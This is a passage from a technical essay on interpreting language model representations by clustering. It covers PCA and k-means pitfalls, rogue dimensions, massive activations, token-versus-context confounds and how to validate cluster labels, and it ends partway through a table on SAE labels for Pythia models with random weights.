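In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, most of the data did not form dense groups. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They averaged the layer-15 vectors over each sentence of the model's reasoning, so their results are about sentences rather than tokens. They sampled 25,000 of the 153,622 sentences for clustering and used PCA to reduce the vectors to 100 dimensions, which kept about 78% of the variance.

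HDBSCAN classed 77.1% of the sentences as noise. The team instead used k-means with 12 clusters for its main analysis, partly because k-means assigns every sentence to a cluster. They then compared the clusters with labels for what each sentence does, such as describing the grid or working out a move. The normalised mutual information between clusters and labels was 0.131, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (an exact match). Twelve clusters could not reach 1 against a smaller number of labels, but 0.131 is low even so. With four equally common labels, for instance, the maximum would be about 0.7.

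Averaging may have hidden some groups. If a sentence contains tokens from two dense regions, their average can fall in the empty space between those regions. HDBSCAN also labels a group's vectors as noise when the sample contains too few of them for the chosen settings, so 77.1% noise does not prove that the sentences form a continuum.

The k-means clusters were still informative. Okcu and colleagues identified the point in each reasoning text after which the model's preferred move no longer changed. One cluster contained 14.0% of the sentences at these points, compared with 5.9% of sentences at matching positions elsewhere in the same texts. Dividing a continuum can therefore produce useful categories, as age bands do in medicine. Gaps between clusters are also unnecessary when k-means is used only to save computation, for example by replacing attention keys and queries with centroids.

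### Curves and circles

Some representations have a clear structure but don't form groups. Doimo and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models arrange days and months in circles and use circular and cylindrical shapes for some arithmetic.

The vectors for each day of the week may form a dense group, with the seven groups arranged in a ring. K-means with k = 7 could find the days, but a list of its clusters would not show that Sunday lies next to Monday. With k = 3, it would cut the ring into arbitrary arcs. A quantity that varies smoothly, such as the time of day in minutes, may have no correct k.

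Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN can return a whole ring as one cluster, even if the ring's opposite sides are far apart, because it links each point to its neighbours. If the two methods cluster a region very differently, the region may be curved, and a researcher should plot it before naming its parts.

### Recurrent networks with known states

Nobody knows the true list of states in a language model, so the clusters can't be checked against it. The list is known for recurrent networks trained on regular languages, which are formal languages simple enough for a finite-state machine to recognise. For instance, a machine that checks whether a string contains an even number of a's needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". Researchers have long tried to recover such machines by clustering a trained network's hidden vectors and recording which cluster follows which.

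Kolen (1994) objected in *Fool's Gold* that this procedure can produce machines that exist only in the observer's measurements. A small example illustrates the problem. Let a network's hidden state be a single number x between 0 and 1, and let each input bit b, which is 0 or 1, change it as follows:

x′ = (x + b)/2

If the bits are random, x spreads evenly over the interval. K-means with k = 2 then cuts the interval at 0.5, and the two clusters correspond exactly to the last bit. With k = 4, the clusters correspond to the last two bits. Dividing the interval into any number of equal parts gives a valid machine, in which the current cluster and the next bit always determine the next cluster. A clean set of transitions therefore doesn't show that the network has k states. The observer chose k, and the network's state is a continuous record of its past inputs.

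Muskardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*, tested how often the clusters correspond to true states. They trained more modern recurrent networks on regular languages, clustered the hidden vectors, and measured each cluster's ambiguity with an entropy-based score, which is low when all the vectors come from one true state and high when they come equally from several. Clustering worked for these languages, especially when the network had learned the language well.

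Its accuracy fell substantially for context-free languages, which include nested brackets. To recognise these, a network must track how many brackets are open, and because that number has no fixed limit, no finite list of states is enough. The team concluded that clustering does not reliably summarise recurrent networks that process natural language, which also has nested structure. The result doesn't transfer directly to transformers, since they can look back at earlier tokens instead of storing everything in one vector, but it suggests that clusters will match a model's states best when the task has few distinct states.

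### What would decide the question

Whether token representations in a given model and layer form groups or a continuum depends on the density of points between neighbouring clusters, measured along the most densely populated path connecting them. Measuring along the straight line between two centroids is not enough, because if the points form a ring, that line crosses empty space even though the points are continuous around the ring.

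A researcher could find the peaks and routes in one set of documents and measure the densities in another. The second set matters because each vector used to compute a centroid pulls it slightly towards itself, which in thousands of dimensions can make those vectors look separated when new ones are not. Repeating the measurement with ten times as much text would distinguish real gaps from places the first sample happened to miss.

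The trained model separates two groups of contexts at a given layer if the density of vectors between them stays far below the density at their centres as the sample grows, and if the gap is absent in both an untrained copy of the model and a Gaussian with the same covariance. A further test is to write texts that fall between the two contexts, such as passages that mix legal and medical language. The gap came from the choice of corpus if the new vectors fill it, and from the model if they still fall on one side or the other. The answer may differ between pairs of clusters, so a single layer can contain both real groups and arbitrary divisions of a continuum.

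## Does PCA keep what the model uses?

Researchers who compress vectors with PCA before clustering often report how much variance they kept, such as the 78% in Okcu and colleagues' work on reasoning sentences. This figure is reassuring only if directions with more variance matter more to the model, which PCA assumes but does not test. Like k-means, PCA does not use the later layers' weights, which can amplify low-variance directions and suppress high-variance ones.

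### Two variables of unequal size

Suppose a layer represents two binary variables along perpendicular directions. The first, x, is 3 or −3, and the second, y, is 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The variances are 9 and 1, so the first principal component is the x direction and keeps 90% of the total variance.

With k = 2 and one vector for each combination, k-means also splits on x, because that gives J = 4, while splitting on y gives J = 36. With k = 4, k-means on the full vectors can find y too. But once PCA removes y, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) become the same point, and no value of k can separate them.

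Suppose the next layer computes 10y and ignores x. All the variation in its output comes from the 10% of the variance that PCA discarded. The clusters would have no spread around their centroids but would give no information about the output.

### Easy and hard features in a trained network

Training can produce this situation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to answer an easy question and a hard one about strings of 32 bits. The easy question was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether four other bits contained an odd number of ones. The network got both right on every new string it was tested on, and it computed both answers in the same way from its last hidden layer.

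Nevertheless, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of that layer's variance and the hard one for about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components shows two clusters, which match the easy feature exactly but mix the two values of the hard one. When the researchers passed on only those two components, the network still got every easy answer right, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Training the network on more easy features pushed the hard one into even later components.

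Lampinen and colleagues found several causes:

- **Learning order.** Features that the network learns earlier tend to take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.
- **Complexity.** A network can compute a hard feature through different intermediate results, which spread its variance over more directions. When the team counted all of these and also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared.
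- **Prevalence.** Features present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

How common a feature is matters particularly when clustering text, because PCA can discard a rare context type even if it moves the vector as far as a common one does. A feature that moves the vector by a distance d and is present in a share p of tokens contributes a variance of d²p(1 − p). With d = 10, the variance is 25 if the feature is present in half the tokens and about 0.1 if it is present in one in a thousand.

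The bias sometimes favours more complex features. In transformers that Lampinen and colleagues trained on strings of nested brackets, nesting depth accounted for the most variance in one part of the model, while a simpler feature, the type of the first bracket, accounted for the most in another. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that the missing features are the complex ones.

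The top components are still relevant. When Lampinen and colleagues moved the hidden vectors along the easy feature's direction, they could flip every easy answer without changing a hard one. Smaller movements along the hard feature's direction did the same for the hard answers, leaving the easy ones unchanged. *Representation biases* argues that analysing representations reveals real parts of the computation, but perhaps not all of them. Interventions don't fully solve this problem, because researchers usually use tools such as PCA and clustering to choose what to intervene on. They may confirm that the model uses the features they found without testing others that the tools missed.

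### Rogue dimensions

In transformers, a few very large coordinates can affect distances more than all the others combined. Part of their size comes from the common offset from the origin described earlier. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) averaged the vectors for each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens in GPT-2 in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. At the last layer, the centre of these averages was 379 units from the origin, while the averages were only about 115 units from their centre. PCA always removes this offset by subtracting the overall average.

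A coordinate that also varies widely is a bigger problem. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to five "rogue dimensions" dominated both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance in the later layers of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. When they removed one of the 768 dimensions in BERT's eleventh layer, the new similarities between random pairs of tokens explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 50 and 999 others have a standard deviation of 1. That coordinate accounts for 71% of the variance, so it becomes the first principal component and k-means splits along it first.

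At a given layer, the model may hardly use the coordinates that dominate similarity between representations. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual coordinates of the last layer to zero and found that the dominant ones had very little effect on the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. The mismatch between a coordinate's influence on similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. Many of the dominant coordinates responded to full stops or to the first position in the text, so clusters based on them would mainly reflect punctuation and position.

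These four models are old, but newer ones also have a few outsized coordinates. Adler and colleagues counted those whose typical size was more than 15 times the median in at least one layer. They found 14 of the 4,096 coordinates in Llama-3.1-8B and 53 of the 5,120 in Qwen-3-14B.

### Massive activations at the first token

The most extreme values occur at only a few tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) studies these "massive activations" in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers add huge values to a few coordinates, the residual stream carries them through the middle of the model, and layers near the end cancel them. The token's meaning matters little, since in each of seven models over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first in the text. Full stops and line breaks can produce them too.

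The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. This moves its vector towards a direction that an early MLP amplifies strongly. Mao, Chen and colleagues traced the onset of this amplification to a single coordinate of the MLP's input (*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, 2026). The resulting vector can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than those of other tokens, according to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026).

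These tokens are often also attention sinks, which many heads attend to strongly regardless of what the tokens mean. By attending mostly to a sink, a head can avoid adding much to the current token's representation.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one huge vector is enough to dominate the leading direction of a text's representations. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The leading direction then accounts for a share of at least

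(M + αR) / (M + R)

of the total squared length, where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the other vectors align with the first. For a text of 512 tokens in which the first vector has length 100 and the others have length 1, the share is at least 95%, even with α = 0. This result is for vectors that have not been centred, but centring hardly helps. If the other vectors point in random directions, the first component still has about 95% of the variance.

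A researcher who keeps enough components to explain 95% of the variance may therefore keep just one, which separates the first token from the rest. Keeping a fixed number, such as 50, is safer because the massive activations take up only a few of them.

Unlike the rogue dimensions in GPT-2's last layer, massive activations affect the model's computation. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the MLP output that creates them in Llama-3-8B, the attention sinks disappeared. But models don't need massive activations to predict well. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with different normalisation steps, and adding one step reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 while slightly improving predictions. So two models can predict text about equally well and have very different first principal components.

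### What preprocessing does to the clusters

Each common remedy changes which differences k-means can see.

| Step | Effect on k-means | What it may destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | None by itself, but it changes the effect of normalising | Nothing that k-means uses |
| Normalising each vector to length one | Clusters follow direction, and long vectors no longer dominate | Differences in length |
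| Standardising each coordinate to the same variance | Rogue dimensions no longer dominate | Distinctions that high-variance coordinates carry |
| Whitening | All directions count equally | Groups, if most directions contain noise |
| Dropping the first position | Removes most of the largest vectors | Contexts that occur only at the start of a text |

It is better to drop the first position before computing the average than after. Suppose one token in 512 has a vector of length 1,000, and the rest have length 1 and point in random directions. The large vectors shift the average by about 2 units, twice the length of an ordinary vector. Subtracting this average gives all the ordinary vectors a common offset, so two unrelated ones then have a cosine of about 0.8. Any full stops and line breaks with massive activations will remain, but removing them would also remove sentence endings that some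 researchers want to study.

Normalising loses less than it might seem, because the model also rescales each vector before every attention or MLP step. But length still affects how easily later layers can change a vector's direction. Adding an update of length 1 at right angles to a vector turns it by 45 degrees if the vector has length 1, but by only about 6 degrees if it has length 10.

Standardising worked best among the corrections that Timkey and van Schijndel compared. It brought the models' word similarities closer to human judgements in all but BERT's early layers. But it does not always help. Adler and colleagues measured the share of variance that token identity explained. Standardising raised this share from 40% to 90% at the input to GPT-2's first layer, but lowered it from 52% to 32% in an early layer of Gemma-2-2B, because the coordinates with the most variance there helped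 to distinguish tokens.

Whitening goes further by rotating the vectors onto their principal components and scaling every component to the same variance. In the example with x and y, the four points become the corners of a square, and k-means with k = 2 is as likely to split on y as on x. But whitening amplifies noise as much as signal. The small network of Lampinen and colleagues has two outputs, so at most two directions in its last hidden layer can affect its answers. Whitening would give every other direction the same weight as those two.

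Whitening also makes the variance equal in every direction, which nearly rules out clusters when there are many more dimensions than groups. The centres of k groups differ along at most k − 1 directions, so after whitening 4,096 dimensions, the differences between 64 groups can account for at most 63/4,096 of the variance, or about 1.5%. Whitening only the first 50 components avoids much of this problem but can't restore what PCA removed. When Mickus and colleagues trained sets of word and sentence vectors for classification, the vectors became more clustered as their variance became less even. Their claim that an even spread rules out clusters is too strong, though, since a square with a tight group at each corner has equal variance in both directions.

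### Testing the number of components

A researcher can measure what PCA discards by passing only the kept components on to the rest of the model:

1. Compute the average μ and the principal components on one set of documents, leaving out the first position.
2. Cluster the vectors with several numbers of components, such as 2, 10, 50, 200 and all of them. Compare the results using the adjusted Rand index, and repeat each run with new starting centres to see how much the clusters vary anyway.
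3. On a second set of documents, replace each vector h at the chosen layer with h′ = μ + VVᵀ(h − μ), where the columns of V are the kept components. Leave the first position unchanged so that the attention sink still works.
4. Let the model continue from h′ and record its prediction loss.

The baseline is the loss with no components, when every vector equals μ. Suppose the loss is 3 nats normally, 8 with no components and 5 with 50 components. The 50 components then recover (8 − 5)/(8 − 3) = 60% of the lost performance, even if they keep 90% of the variance. The researcher should also calculate this figure separately for each context type of interest, because an average can hide a complete failure on a rare type.

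A high loss may partly reflect the unusual vectors that the replacement creates. To check this, the researcher can keep the chosen components of h and take the rest from a random token, so that each component stays within its normal range. A low loss shows that the kept components are enough for these documents, though a simplified model can still fail on new data.

Steps 2 and 4 can give different results. In the example with x and y, k-means with k = 2 finds the same clusters whether PCA keeps one component or both, but without y the output is wrong for at least half the inputs. Finding the same clusters with different numbers of components is therefore no evidence that PCA has kept what the model uses.

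## Do clusters track the context, or the current and next token?

K-means separates vectors mainly by their largest differences, and in many layers those come from the token itself. A cluster that a researcher labels "medical text" may contain little more than occurrences of the word "patient". It may also reflect which token the model expects next, or the current token's position in the text. All three vary with the topic of a text, so a cluster based on any of them can look like it represents a type of context.

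### Predicting the topic from one word

Suppose a sample has 50 occurrences of "patient", 45 in medical texts and 5 in legal ones, and 50 of "court", 5 in medical texts and 45 in legal ones. K-means puts every "patient" in one cluster and every "court" in the other. Guessing "medical" for the first cluster and "legal" for the second is right 90% of the time. But guessing from the word alone is just as accurate, so the clusters give no additional information about the context.

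Mutual information measures how much the cluster C reveals about the topic T:

I(C; T) = sum over all c and t of p(c, t) log₂ [p(c, t) / (p(c) p(t))]

It is zero if the two are unrelated, and at most 1 bit for two equally common topics. The conditional form measures what the cluster adds for someone who already knows the word W:

I(C; T | W) = H(T | W) − H(T | C, W)

Here H is the uncertainty that remains about the topic, in bits. The table compares three ways of clustering the 100 tokens.

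| What the clusters record | Accuracy on topic | Information about topic | Information beyond the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word only | 90% | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| The topic only | 100% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| The word, with each word split imperfectly by topic | 96% | 0.79 bits | 0.26 bits |

The last row has four clusters, two for each word. They mostly separate each word's medical uses from its legal uses, but one medical and one legal use of each word fall in the wrong cluster. The clusters carry information about context, but none of them groups the medical uses of both words together, as a general "medical" type would have to.

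Small clusters inflate these figures. If each of the 100 tokens had its own cluster, the information beyond the word would reach its maximum of 0.47 bits, even though the clusters would reflect no pattern. To correct for this, a researcher can shuffle the cluster labels among the occurrences of each word, recompute the figure and subtract the result from the original. For one-token clusters, the shuffled value is also 0.47 bits, so the corrected figure is zero.

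We can also condition on the next token and the position, in addition to W. Few tokens in a sample will share all three, so it is usually easier to collect examples that match on them.

### Other controls

For the simplest check, which needs no topic labels, Berger calculated the share of each word's occurrences that fall in a given cluster. If the share is close to 1 for most words in a cluster, context hardly affects whether they belong to it.

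A researcher can also cluster the input embeddings, before any attention, to see how well the token alone predicts the topic. Word counts from the surrounding passage are a stronger baseline. Clusters that predict the topic better than the input embeddings but no better than the word counts reflect context, but perhaps only which words appear nearby.

Another option is to subtract each token's average vector from its individual vectors. *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (2023) did this after removing positional information, leaving a remainder that might hold grammar and context. The subtraction separates token from context most cleanly if their contributions to the vector are additive. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), the task and the current token together explained most of the variance late in a text, but that alone does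 not show that their contributions are additive.

Even if they do, subtracting averages can fail when a word is much more common in one topic. Suppose a medical context adds 1 to the vector along some direction and a legal context subtracts 1. The average is then 0.8 for "patient" and −0.8 for "court", and subtracting it leaves these values:

| Word | Medical context | Legal context |
|---|---|---|
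| "patient" | 0.2 (45 uses) | −1.8 (5 uses) |
| "court" | 1.8 (5 uses) | −0.2 (45 uses) |

With k = 3, k-means puts the 90 typical uses, half medical and half legal, in one cluster and each set of rare uses in its own cluster. The clusters now separate typical from unusual uses of a word. Giving both topics equal weight in each average fixes this, because both averages become zero and the values stay at 1 and −1.

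Clustering the occurrences of a single word avoids the problem, but accuracy is still a poor measure, because labeling every "patient" as medical would be correct 90% of the time. The useful measure is how many of the five legal uses are clustered separately from the medical ones.

### Clusters that resemble topics

Thompson and Mimno's 2020 work on topic modelling is the best-known case of clusters that seem to follow subject matter. They ran BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa on Wikipedia articles, US Supreme Court opinions and Amazon reviews, took vectors from the last three layers, normalised them, and ran k-means with 50, 100 and 500 clusters. Before clustering, they removed words that occurred in fewer than five documents or in more than a quarter of them, which excluded most function words.

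The paper compared its clusters with LDA, a standard topic model that uses only word counts. One measure was whether a cluster's 20 most common words tend to occur near each other in a separate collection of news articles. BERT's clusters matched LDA on this measure at 50 and 100 clusters and did better at 500. GPT-2's last layer gave poor clusters that resembled one another, probably because nearly all its vectors point in similar directions. The two layers before it worked much better. RoBERTa did badly in all three layers, with many very small clusters and a few vague ones. One cluster consisted almost entirely of "game", "games" and "Game". The paper found no clear cause, but since such similar models gave different results, findings from one may not apply to the others.

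Clusters can score well on word co-occurrence, a measure of topic quality, without using context. "Hospital", "doctor" and "nurse" occur together in news articles, so a cluster that collects every use of those words gets a high score. Earlier work had obtained topic-like groups using a single vector for each word.

The better evidence for context comes from words that appear in several clusters. In both BERT and GPT-2, "metal" appeared in one cluster with chemical elements and another with musical genres, and "land" appeared in one with verbs for arriving and another with nouns, about property in BERT and terrain in GPT-2. LDA also separated the two senses of "metal", so word counts are enough for that case, but it did not separate the verb "land" from the noun. The clusters follow grammar as well as topic. They were more uniform in part of speech than LDA's topics, and some had no obvious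 subject, such as one of comparison words like "than", "beyond" and "twice".

### From the current token to the next

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, used k-means to measure the confound. They trained small six-layer transformers, took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, and divided each layer's vectors into many clusters. They then calculated the mutual information between the cluster and each of two tokens, the current one and the one to be predicted. *How does Architecture Influence the Base Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models?* (2024) later applied the same approach to GPT and BERT models, with 2,000 clusters.

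In the left-to-right language model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer while information about the next token rose. A model trained like BERT to fill in missing words first lost information about the current token, then recovered it in the top two layers because it has to predict that token. Results for the upper layers of BERT therefore don't carry over to GPT-type models.

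Voita and colleagues also found that in the early layers, the vectors closest together tended to come from similar positions in the sentence, and that this tendency weakened with depth. Their models add position to the starting vector. Llama and Qwen models bring it in through attention instead, so the pattern may differ there. Okcu and colleagues controlled for position by comparing sentences from matching places in the same reasoning texts, a sensible precaution for any model.

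Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) made the most direct recent measurement in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*. They cut Wikipedia passages off at a noun in the fourth sentence and recorded Qwen3-8B's vector for that noun at every layer. Each sample had 10,000 passages, divided equally among a number of nouns that ranged from 1 to 10,000 across samples. For a vector whose noun ended k other passages in the sample, they found the k nearest neighbours and counted how many came from those passages.

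In early and middle layers, the share was close to 1. Passages on unrelated subjects were neighbours because they ended in the same word. In the most varied samples, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the final layers, still far above chance, which would be 0.0002 with 5,000 nouns, for example. Osman and colleagues do not fully explain the fall, but it fits the shift towards the next token that Voita and colleagues found.

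These results suggest that what clusters capture depends on the number of clusters, k. In a sample of 25 nouns with 400 passages each, k-means at a middle layer with k = 25 would probably produce clusters that roughly match the nouns. With k = 10 it would have to merge nouns. With k = 250 it would have to split them, and context is the main thing left to split them by. What the clusters capture therefore depends as much on the sample's vocabulary as on k.

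The number of different words in each group can even reverse a comparison. Osman and colleagues estimated the number of directions in which the vectors vary locally, and found more for nouns than for prepositions at nearly every layer. But the sample had over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. With 25 words of each kind and 400 uses of each word, prepositions varied in more directions. A comparison between medical and legal contexts also needs to match the number of words and the uses of each word.

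*Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern across depth from interventions on three models doing a task about months. Changing the representation of the starting month had the most effect in the early layers, while changing that of the last token had the most effect in roughly the last third of the layers.

Models also differ in how much information they keep about the current token. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Learning is Forgetting*. One of their estimates was how much information a model's vectors carry about the current and previous token together, beyond what the current token accounts for. They averaged over layers, so the figures don't show how the information changes with depth. Most of the information concerned the current token and the three before it. The OLMo2 model with 1 billion parameters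 held proportionally more information about the current token and less about the context than the versions with 7 and 32 billion. Across 47 models, those with a smaller share of information about the token and a larger share about the context tended to score better on benchmarks.

The regions that Shafran and colleagues found also track tokens more closely in Gemma-2-2B than in the larger Llama-3.1-8B, although the two models differ in more than size. Conklin and colleagues use "context" to mean the last few words, so a model could score highly on it without distinguishing medical from legal text.

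### Contexts that allow the same next words

Training may group contexts that have similar continuations, so a cluster's tie to the next token is not simply a defect. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, worked out what these groups should look like.

Their theory starts from a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training text and 0 otherwise. Subtracting each column's average gives a centred table. Here is a small example:

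| Next word | After "want to" | After "have to" | After "was very" |
|---|---|---|---|
| run | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| eat | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| happy | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| tall | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

In the theory, a model trained for long enough arranges its context vectors according to the main patterns in this table. "Want to" and "have to" have the same column, so their vectors point in the same direction, and "was very" points the opposite way. In this limit, only whether a word ever follows a context matters, not how often it does. The model learns the strongest patterns first. In a two-layer transformer trained on sentences about living things, the division into animals and plants appeared by the 20th pass through the data, and finer groups such as "lives in water" appeared later.

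Zhao and Thrampoulidis tested the idea on 10,000 short contexts from children's stories and 10,000 from Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. K-means on the main patterns grouped words into categories such as past-tense verbs, names and numbers. A second method grouped words and contexts by whether their scores on each of the top few patterns were positive or negative. It matched contexts ending in "want to" or "have to" with infinitives, and those ending in "was so" or "was very" with adjectives.

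Most of these groups are grammatical, which the paper attributes to the small datasets and short contexts. GPT-2 gave more varied groups of words. The theory assumes that vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, but the smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. It also treats each context's vector as free to take any value, so it leaves out how attention and the MLPs make some vectors easier to produce than others. It is best seen as an account of how training pushes the vectors, mainly in the last layers.

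*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) measures how much of the variation in real models' vectors follows the next token, one layer before the end, in 14 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. It groups the vectors by the token that actually came next, groups those tokens into ten broad categories with k-means, and splits the variance into three parts.

| Source of variance | Share in 13 models | Share in GPT-2 XL |
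|---|---|---|
| Differences among contexts with the same next token | 79–91% | 69% |
| Differences between next tokens in the same category | 4–13% | 4% |
| Differences between categories of next token | 4–12% | 28% |

So the vectors are far from copies of the next token, even this late in the model. Abrahao interprets the large first share as stored context. But the vectors are sorted only by next token, so that share also includes the current token and the position.

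The actual next token is also an imperfect stand-in for the model's prediction. Grouping by next token separates two passages that end in "she moved to" if one continues with "Paris" and the other with "London", even though the model may give much the same probabilities in both. It also groups together all contexts followed by "the", which can have very different predictions. Grouping by the full predicted distribution would be a better test. As explained earlier, a small share of variance does not rule out clear next-token clusters.

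### Genre in Mistral-7B

In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a passage's genre can be predicted from Mistral-7B's activations. They averaged the activations over each passage and trained simple classifiers on the averages. The best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1 on passages that Mistral had written in five categories, including code, narrative and speech. On web texts in eight broader categories, the best score was 0.71.

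As a control, they trained the same classifiers on activations from a copy of Mistral with random weights, and those classifiers did worse. Training Mistral therefore made genre easier to read from its activations. But training also makes the words themselves easier to read, and words can indicate genre. For example, brackets and semicolons are common in code, and "you" is common in instructions. So the result does not show whether the activations contain anything about genre beyond vocabulary. The study did not train a classifier on the word counts of the same passages, which would have tested this.

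The study also does not show that the passages form clusters in Mistral, because its classifiers learned from the genre labels. Its cluster plots come from a different model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which turns whole texts into vectors. In those plots, the groups partly matched the categories of the generated passages, but the categories of the web texts overlapped heavily.

### Where context does show

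Clusters that separate uses of a single word are the clearest sign that clusters track context, because the token is the same in each. *TopoAct* (2019), a tool for exploring the shape of activations, found that BERT's vectors for prepositions split into two branches. Both branches contained "in", used for times in one and for places in the other. It also found a split in the uses of "after" and "when".

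However, BERT's representation of a word also depends on the words after it, so the representations of "in" in "in 1998" and "in Paris" may differ only because of "1998" and "Paris". The Qwen2.5 clusters for "in", described earlier, are more informative because a left-to-right model doesn't use later tokens. Even so, the clusters for "in" after a verb and at the start of a sentence could reflect the preceding token alone. The cluster for "in" in medical texts is the most likely to reflect wider context.

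One model can have some clusters that track the token and others that track the context. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) clusters attention keys, the vectors that heads match against queries to determine where to attend. One cluster mainly contained "colors" from many different descriptions. Another contained punctuation and function words from a passage about colour perception, so no single token can explain it. But its members share a passage, and perhaps a range of positions, as well as a subject. We could conclude that the subject matters only if the cluster also contained tokens from other passages about colour.

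*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* showed that raw vectors do less well at the level of reasoning steps, where they formed word-based clusters.

### Establishing a context type beyond the token

The hardest part is separating the topic from the prediction, because the topic affects which token is likely to come next. After "the", "patient" is more likely in a medical text and "court" is more likely in a legal one. In some phrases, though, the next word barely depends on the topic. For example, "in order" is nearly always followed by "to". If the vectors for "order" in this phrase still divide by topic, the previous, current and next tokens can't be the reason.

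A test for a "medical text" type could go as follows:

1. Collect medical and legal documents, with labels from someone who has not seen the clusters.
2. Find phrases like "in order" that occur in both at similar positions, and keep the cases where the model's predictions for the next token are nearly the same.
3. Fit the clusters on some documents and measure the information beyond the word on others, minus the value for shuffled labels.
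4. Check whether the medical uses of different words fall into the same cluster, including words that were absent when the clusters were fitted.
5. Write pairs of texts that begin with a medical or a legal paragraph and end with the same twenty words, and see whether the last token's cluster still depends on the opening.

Step 4 distinguishes a general type from a separate medical variant of each word, and step 5 distinguishes the topic of a document from the vocabulary of the last few words. A negative result in step 2 is harder to interpret. As Voita and colleagues point out, a token's representation has to support the prediction at its own position and supply information to later tokens. A model may not need the topic at "order" for either purpose, because later tokens can get it from elsewhere in the text. The distinction could then be missing at "order" but present at the next token.

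## What does a readable label prove?

A cluster's label is a guess about thousands of tokens, based on the few contexts that a person or a language model has read. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) labels clusters in a typical way, although it groups tokens by how their loss changed during training, not by their vectors. It bases each label on the cluster's most common tokens and parts of speech, and on the ten contexts closest to the medoid (the member with the smallest total distance to the others).

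### How a label can mislead

The contexts closest to a cluster's centre are the least likely to contradict its label, so checking only those doesn't show how much of the cluster the label fits. If 20 contexts chosen at random from the cluster all fit the label, a researcher can be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of the cluster fails to fit, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect for SAE features. One language model wrote labels for a feature using either the passages that activated it most strongly or a sample of all the passages that activated it. Another model then used each label to predict which passages activated the feature. For one feature, the strongest examples led to a label about buffers that separate or protect things, but the wider sample also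 contained "buff" and "Buffy". Predictions from the wider sample's label were right for 93% of passages, compared with 74% for the label based on the strongest examples.

Wider samples gave better labels on average, but not for every feature. For a feature about food, the label from the strongest examples was right 89% of the time. The label from the wider sample, a vague description of prepositions and articles, was right only 54% of the time.

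A label chosen after reading the examples can also fit them by chance. Suppose a theme such as "formal writing" fits half of all passages. The probability that it fits all ten of a random sample is 1 in 1,024. But a labeller who could have noticed any of 1,000 such themes, all independent, has a 62% chance of finding at least one that fits all ten. The chosen theme has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of fitting ten new random passages, so new passages are a much better test of the label.

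Some labellers also have no way to report that they found nothing. Paulo and colleagues prompted their model to describe the patterns in the examples and end every answer with an interpretation, though it could leave out uninformative examples. A similar procedure, applied to a model with random weights, gave one feature a label about people or entities with authority over something. The feature was active on "Stark" in its three strongest examples, which were "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark".

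A cluster's theme can also come from the corpus. If 60% of the passages in a news collection are about politics, most clusters will contain a lot of political text. A label is informative only if its theme is more common inside the cluster than outside it.

### Labels for models with random weights

The "Stark" feature comes from an experiment by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model.

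| Version | Starting vectors of tokens | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random | Random |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Learned | Random |
| Step 0 | As before training | As before training |
| Control | New random vector at every occurrence | Learned |

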